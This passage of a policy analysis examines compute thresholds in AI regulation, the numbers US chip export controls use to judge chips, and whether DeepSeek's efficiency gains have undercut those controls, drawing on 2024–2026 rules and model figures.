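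The EU and the states count reinforcement learning as training, so its operations add to the total, but each one can add more capability than an operation in pretraining. Heim and Koessler estimate that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model just below the EU threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. As developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, it will make up more of the count, though nobody has shown that the gains grow in proportion.

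Computation at the time of use does not enter the count at all. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes:

| Way of answering | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Short direct answer | 500 | 10^14 |
| Long chain of reasoning | 50,000 | 10^16 |
| 100 long attempts, keeping the best | 5 million | 10^18 |

The last method uses 10,000 times as much computation as the first and can solve much harder problems, at least where someone can check which attempt succeeded. It still uses only a ten-millionth of the EU threshold. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed, as chips often do when generating text, the 100 attempts take one chip less than three hours. That costs about $5 at the first section's rental price, which would not stop a malicious user who needed one good answer.

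A developer therefore can't tell from the training count how capable the model will be when someone runs it for longer. Users can also keep improving their methods for running it longer after release. A regulator could add the operations used for answering to the total, but that would mostly measure popularity, since a weak model with a hundred million users would have a far higher total than a dangerous model with ten users.

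Rules that count one kind of computation may also push developers toward another. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Training-compute thresholds avoid part of this problem because they count both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers would still have a similar incentive to rely on computation when a model is used, although they already have strong commercial reasons to do that.

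### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 operations, which McCandlish describes as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss strong models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. More Claude models would come under regulation, which Anthropic considers reasonable.

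The disclosure supports the first half of this case well. If frontier models are below 10^26, a law meant for them needs a lower number or a different test. But even a 10^25 threshold would miss some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the Chinese model in the earlier catch-up forecast, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. By the erosion formula, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also postpone the problem by between seven months and two years.

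David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that a rule reaching so far below the frontier would burden smaller companies and independent developers whose models are much less capable. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, so the rule could protect them from competition.

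McCandlish's post, four days later, undercuts Sacks's factor of 100. The compute used for most of the 2026 Claude models is within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Sacks's figure may still be about right for the very largest runs, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next one will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But it is too large for typical frontier models, which a threshold also has to catch.

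The objection about cost is stronger. At the rental price used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, that price will halve about every 21 months, so steadily smaller companies will reach the threshold. The fixed costs of testing and reporting would burden those companies, while Anthropic would hardly notice them, even if it had more models to report.

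How much this matters depends on the rest of the law. Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If the law defined "large" as California does, by revenue above $500 million, it would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind. The objection has more force in the EU, where the same threshold applies without a revenue test. However, a revenue test also exempts a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model.

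### Compute as a first filter

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article in Transformer, describes a two-stage system that uses the compute threshold as a first filter, an idea Heim and Koessler share. Regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above the threshold, and would restrict only the models that the tests showed to be dangerous. Without the filter, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to capability, and many can be measured only after release.

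A 2025 expert report for California's governor made a similar argument. It described compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The report said regulators should also use risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects.

This defense works well for models that cross the threshold without being dangerous. Their developers have to do some testing and paperwork, and the second stage then exempts them, as the EU's rebuttal procedure can. A hundred unnecessary filings would be a nuisance, and raising the threshold would reduce their number.

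It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage. The threshold should therefore be low enough that it rarely misses a dangerous model, even if it catches many harmless ones. That favors 10^25 over 10^26 and suggests that fitting the threshold tightly around a handful of companies is a mistake. It also favors a fallback like the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, which the American states lack. Transformer mentions a cruder version from drafts of SB 1047, California's earlier AI safety bill, which would have covered models as capable as those above the threshold.

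Transformer's case also depends on frontier models being the ones trained with the most compute, a pattern Transformer described as consistent. It suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4 and the expected size of GPT-5. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's disclosure is further evidence that training compute no longer reliably ranks the leading models. Compute still separates the leading models from the great majority, since nobody has shown a frontier model trained with, say, 10^23 operations.

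Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, wrote in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that she expected fixed thresholds to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that better data and extra computation when a model is used can replace training compute, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She suggested that governments that use thresholds anyway should let them change over time and combine them with other measures.

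One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier. By the rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so the newer model needed roughly a fifth as many. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's view, which is only that cutting compute makes a model worse if the algorithm stays the same. Llama had better data and a better training method, and Falcon was not especially efficient for its size.

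Anthropic's disclosure is harder for them to explain, because it concerns models that competed with each other in the same year. Hooker's warning that thresholds could quickly become obsolete now looks right for 10^26 as a definition of the frontier but premature for 10^25 as a filter, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation.

### Calls to revise the number

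When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

In November 2026 Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations that would make the compute threshold less important. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Expanded reporting would address the gap that KQED found in the Hugging Face case more directly than a new threshold would. Standards for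 all companies would raise Sacks's objection more strongly, unless they were much lighter for small developers.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write and regularly update. It objects that 10^26 will soon cover hundreds of models, and that efficient or distilled models will escape it. The evidence from 2026 supports the second objection more than the first. No single number can fix both problems, which is a reason to define the category by capability. But someone would still have to decide which models to test, and compute is one of the few things a developer knows before a model exists.

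By August 2026, Illinois had become the third state to write the 10^26 compute threshold into law, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

California's review may come too early to make full use of the new evidence. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for comments on the definitions, six months before McCandlish's post. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the purposes of the state's law allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26, the department would find it harder to recommend a lower one.

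## What chip export controls measure

A training-compute threshold applies to operations that a developer has performed or plans to perform, but an export control applies to a chip before its buyer has used it, so the government has to judge the chip by its specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, began in October 2022 with limits on a chip's speed and its links to other chips. It has since added measures of silicon area, memory bandwidth, transistor count and rented computing power.

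| Measure | Current value | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 4,800 or more | the chip needs a license for China |
| TPP with performance density | 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more | the same, for smaller data-center chips |
| Memory bandwidth density | more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter | separately sold HBM needs a license |
| TPP and total memory bandwidth | under 21,000 and under 6,500 GB per second | an application for China gets a case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal |
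| Transistor count | 30 billion or more | a foundry or packaging firm has to presume that the chip is restricted |
| Aggregate TPP | more than 12,000,000 | a data center serving Chinese-headquartered companies needs licensed chips |

### Total processing performance

The basic formula multiplies speed by the size of the numbers:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put the chip performance score in its present form. A multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations, speedups from sparsity don't count, and a chip's score is the highest it gets in any of its number formats. The score of a package with several processor dies is the sum of their scores.

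An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so halving the bits changes nothing if the speed exactly doubles. Nvidia's GB300 breaks that pattern because its designers gave it extra 4-bit speed:

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Official TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | no 4-bit mode | 15,800 |
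| GB200 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |

The GB300 therefore scores 50% higher than the GB200, although it is no faster at 8 or 16 bits.

TPP captures any gain that raises peak speed at a given bit length, including finer transistors, larger dies and more efficient matrix instructions. It leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. A chip just under the limit of 4,800 can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones if it has a 4-bit mode and its speed doubles each time the bit length halves, as is usual. By the earlier estimate, a developer who learns to train mostly in 4 bits finishes a run about 2.8 times as fast on such a chip, but the chip's TPP stays the same. A training-compute threshold, by contrast, counts all the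 extra operations.

### Performance density

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. The bureau later described such chips as offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability", in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In October 2023 it dropped the condition on links, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself, and added a second measure:

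performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining smaller chips. An H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.4. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to recover most of an H100's performance. But each would still have a density of 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92.

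Spreading the same circuits over more silicon would not help much. Chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 fall into a second, somewhat less restricted band that extends down to a density of 1.6. To fall below that density, the quarter-size chip would need about 2,470 square millimeters of silicon, roughly three of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print. The designer can't make up the area with cheap dies from older processes, because only dies with non-planar transistors, the type used since the 16 nm generation, count toward it.

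Performance density rises with improvements in either lithography or chip design, since both fit more arithmetic into a square millimeter. As they improve, ordinary chips come to exceed the fixed limit. The rule allows for this by exempting chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, unless they score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

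### The H20 and the limits on memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It has much less arithmetic speed than the H100, and more memory:

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | 119% |

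The H20's TPP was just below 2,400, where the second band begins for most chips. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 are restricted only if their density is at least 3.2, and the H20's density was lower than that.

For training, where arithmetic speed is the limit, an H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100. Text generation depends more on memory bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, each user adds about two operations per byte of weights fetched. Under the roofline model, ignoring the users' caches, the H20 is faster than the H100 up to about 44 simultaneous users. Memory bandwidth became more important in 2024 and 2025 as reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning spread.

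*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which the bureau issued in December, introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It restricted stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 GB per second per square millimeter. A current HBM3e stack delivers about 1,000 GB per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, or about 8 GB per second per square millimeter, so the limit covers all the HBM that a modern AI chip would use. The controls were meant to keep these stacks from Chinese companies that would attach them to their own processors. HBM already packaged with a processor was exempt, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20.

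In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a license if it reached 1,400 GB per second for memory, 1,100 for links, or 1,700 for both together. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory threshold. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

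### Terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bureau implemented this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. A chip now gets a case-by-case review if it is below two limits:

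| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | no |

The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's score, so the bureau seems to have chosen the products first and then the limit. The limit is nearly nine times the TPP of the H20, which had needed a license eight months before the announcement.

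The bandwidth figure covers all of a chip's connections to memory, inside or outside its package. It excludes traffic to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, if the link figure already includes that traffic. Exporters must also report link bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package, but neither has a limit. The lack of a memory limit is a considerable omission for AI agents, because the amount of memory determines how many of them a chip can serve. A manufacturer could in principle design a chip for China with the permitted speed and far more memory. The policy guards against this by covering only chips that were on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

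Under the other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that no military user will get access. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. If those customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could get 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP. This cap is the only one of these limits that changes without a new rule, but it depends on sales of an aging product and will stop growing once American customers stop buying it.

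Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Since chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, the tariff is a practical way to collect the 25%. Ferreira's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (2026) reports that by July the government had cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the telecom company ZTE to buy H200s. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, and Beijing had the final say on purchases.

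### Counting transistors at the factory

All these formulas depend on someone reporting a chip's speed honestly. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and its contracts may forbid it to analyze the design files. Even if analysis is allowed, it can be hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. A customer that secretly works for a Chinese company can understate the chip's TPP.

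The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 guidance told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. According to the bureau's 2025 rule, chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the TPP limit. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and pay another company to join them in one package. The bureau therefore chose criteria that are easier to check, namely the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which it can confirm with the packaging firm.

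Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or finer process is a restricted data-center chip. They could rebut the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is on a government list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, or has temporary "authorized" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other listed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
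3. An approved packaging firm makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Authorized status is open to designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries. Eligibility was due to narrow considerably in April 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December.

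The rule estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. At 90 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of TSMC's 7 nm process, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimeters. A process twice as dense would reach that count with half the area. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a processor into small dies doesn't lower it.

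A transistor count reflects progress in lithography and packaging but not in chip design. Nvidia's P100 and RTX 8000, the two chips described earlier that were made with nearly the same manufacturing process, have 15.3 and 18.6 billion transistors and TPPs of about 340 and 2,090. Better design therefore raised TPP sixfold with only a fifth more transistors.

Newer designs have made the 30-billion-transistor limit less reliable. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and an equally efficient chip with 30 billion would score about 5,900, already above the 4,800 limit. At the GB300's performance per transistor, which includes its extra 4-bit speed, the chip would score about 8,700. It would still need a license, because the attestation removes only the presumption, but the foundry would have one less reason to examine it closely.

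### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent a chip that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

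Chinese companies could not own restricted chips abroad without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this applied to any company with its headquarters or parent in China. But Chinese companies could rent chips that someone else owned. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and rented the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

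*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, makes three main changes. The most important requires suppliers to have a license to supply restricted chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule also applies to companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, a list of more than 20 countries according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

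Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the limit works. Data centers count together if a network lets them share work as a single system. A data center that starts with other customers needs a license once it takes on Chinese ones above the limit. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

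The second change requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The requirement depends on the destination and the owner, regardless of the total TPP.

The third change limits how designers in countries where advanced chips require a license can rebut the foundry presumption. A front company in Malaysia, for example, could previously have relied on an approved packaging firm to attest to a low transistor count. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the US government has sharply cut back this route to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies abroad, and that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms may lose business as a result.

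Chips totaling 12,000,000 TPP, running 16-bit calculations at 40% utilization, perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, nearly a quarter of the EU's training threshold. With 8-bit calculations, they could perform twice as many. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a lower threshold for a lighter requirement. Under one exception, exporters had to notify the bureau of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

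The new limit still has gaps. Only linked data centers count together, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be awkward for a single large training run, which needs fast links, but suitable for running finished models. The control also covers only chips already on the restricted list, so a data center full of chips like the H20 might not count. Similarly, Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the Commerce Department left a potential loophole for such chips when it blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in late November.

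### Always one measure behind

Most of these revisions added a quantity that the previous rules had missed:

| What the existing measure missed | What the government added |
|---|---|
| H800: full speed with slower links (2022 rule) | TPP as a sufficient test, and performance density |
| H20: low TPP with fast memory (2023 rule) | limits on memory and link bandwidth |
| Designers who misreport a chip's speed | transistor count and manufacturing process |
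| Chips rented outside China | aggregate TPP by customer's headquarters |

The additions were sensible because each closed a gap that companies were using, and together they describe a chip much better than TPP alone. But the government usually acted a year or more after the product or practice appeared, and each published limit gave designers a new target. The H20, for example, was 1.3% below the relevant TPP limit.

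Technical measurement was also only part of the reason for the delays. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, takes this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end. The H200 decision loosened the controls for reasons unrelated to any flaw in the formulas.

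The fixed total of 12,000,000 TPP covers fewer chips as chips improve:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fit into three racks. This is mostly appropriate for training, since 300 GB200s have the same 16-bit speed as 760 H100s. But more ordinary customers will reach the limit as newer chips replace older ones.

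The same total allows more work running AI agents if the chips are newer. By the earlier estimate, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much of this work as an H100, mainly because it has better memory and links. Two hundred GB300s therefore match about 5,000 H100s, so a Chinese customer at the limit gets more than six times as much agent capacity with GB300s as with H100s. A limit on total memory or bandwidth would reduce that gap, and the January rule already defines both for single chips.

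Hardware specifications don't reflect better algorithms, because the chip is the same whatever software it runs. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a 90-day run at the limit will produce a model that would have taken 7 × 10^24 operations with the older methods. If it improves 16-fold, the median catch-up rate, the equivalent figure is 3.7 × 10^25. Even if efficiency only triples each year, the government would have to cut the limit to about 440,000 TPP within three years to hold capability constant. That is 28 H100s or seven GB300s, few enough that many small businesses would need a license.

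## Whether efficiency gains have offset chip export controls

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model about as good as GPT-4o on many tests, and said it cost $5.6 million to train. V3 became the standard example for the claim that clever engineering has made American chip controls pointless. DeepSeek published enough detail about the model for others to work out where most of the savings came from.

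### Where V3's savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 outperformed all other open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including Llama.

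Three techniques get most of the credit, and they save different things:

| Technique | What it saves | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | operations | 2.5 to 7 times fewer than an equally good dense model |
| 8-bit training | time per operation | at most 2 times faster |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | waiting time | at most about 2 times faster |

The first range comes from the earlier comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense models. Llama is dense and used almost 12 times as many operations as V3, so better data and training methods probably account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 5.

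DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits and kept the more sensitive parts, such as attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

V3's mixture-of-experts design places experts in different servers, so the chips must constantly send tokens back and forth. DeepSeek estimated that this communication took about as long as the calculations themselves. It therefore had the chips exchange data for one batch while calculating on another, and it limited each token to experts in at most four servers.

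V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. An ordinary 16-bit run at 40% utilization would have been slightly faster. So the 8-bit format and the work on communication between chips together restored about normal speed to a model that was hard to train efficiently, on chips with slow links. V3 was therefore cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations.

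V3 is also weaker evidence about today's controls than its fame suggests, because the H800's TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the limit that has applied since October 2023. DeepSeek showed that good software can work around the chip's slow links, but the US government had already tried to fix that weakness in the 2022 rule. On 2,048 H20s, which have 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, the same 54-day run would have taken about a year.

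### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including some work after the main run, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data. The calculation also doesn't include chip purchases, salaries, or the R1-series model whose reasoning the company distilled into V3.

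The figure is a fair estimate of what the final run would cost someone who already had the method, the data and access to a cluster. At the same $2 an hour and 40% utilization, Llama's training operations would cost about $53 million, so V3 was roughly ten times cheaper. But export controls affect all the chips a company needs, including those it uses for failed experiments, and nobody can infer that total from the cost of one successful run.

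### The models of 2026

DeepSeek has published the same figures for its newer models, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
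| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The last column applies the rule of thumb to the main run only. DeepSeek's largest run grew threefold in 16 months, about half the increase expected from the historical trend of fourfold a year. A chip shortage would explain that, but so would a preference for cheap models.

Efficiency kept improving. V4.1-Flash came five months after V4-Pro and, before its final training, was about as good at knowledge, reasoning and coding with less than half the operations. DeepSeek acknowledges that the finished model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

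Other Chinese companies have built larger models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. NDTV reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max Preview has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba ranks it second only to Fable 5. These parameter totals can't be converted into operation counts without the number of active parameters.

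Huawei confirmed that its processors did part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) describes the split between the two as unknown. Tom's Hardware presents V4 as trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, which goes further than Huawei's own statement.

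Chinese chips are clearly good enough for running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses them to serve V4.1-Flash to customers and has released the code. Training models on them is harder. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training, and Epoch AI blames software that is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Meituan may be an exception. The delivery company claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

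### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap is time. Researchers take a new model's score and look up when the first leading model reached it.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, by Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026, by Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| V4-Pro's reasoning, by DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
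| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last two figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi's lag grew by 29 days only because 29 days passed, so the measured lag depends on how recently a Chinese company released a model. Raschka also points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

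The lag has shrunk since V3. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a related index from the same company and finds that V3 was 9.8 months behind at its release, while later open-weight models were typically 2 to 3.5 months behind. SemiAnalysis's comparison was more favorable to V3, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

Public benchmarks probably overstate the performance of these models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on material resembling public questions, deliberately or not. The true lag is therefore more likely to be in the upper half of the table's range than at Raschka's 64 days.

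Limited access to chips can't be the only cause of the lag. Export controls don't limit Amazon's supply, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi.

If the leaders speed up, the gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the historical rate, effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, so a four-month lag is a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute. At twice that pace, which METR estimates for Anthropic, the same lag is a 5.2-fold gap.

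### Chips made and chips owned

China's chip industry looks strong by market share but weak by total output. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up 86% from a year earlier, and Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%, according to data from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia still dominates frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

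Market shares count chips sold in one country, regardless of their speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 2028 figure is so low because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory by then and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which multiplies to an advantage of about 100 times.

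To estimate total chip stocks, researchers convert chips into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, which ignores memory and software.

| Stock or site | Size |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million H100 equivalents |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 | probably under 4 million |
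| China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| Huawei's data center in Horinger | 81,000 |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's best guesses, and the figure for Horinger is from its *Huawei Horinger*. China's total follows from Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, discussed below. It agrees with a separate estimate from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

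Even the smaller stock far exceeds what one training run needs. At 40% utilization, Horinger alone could in theory perform V4-Pro's training operations in under four days, and 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The controls limit how many such runs Chinese companies can carry out, how many experiments they can do, and how many users they can serve, but they were never likely to stop China from training one large model.

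### Does efficiency replace chips or multiply them?

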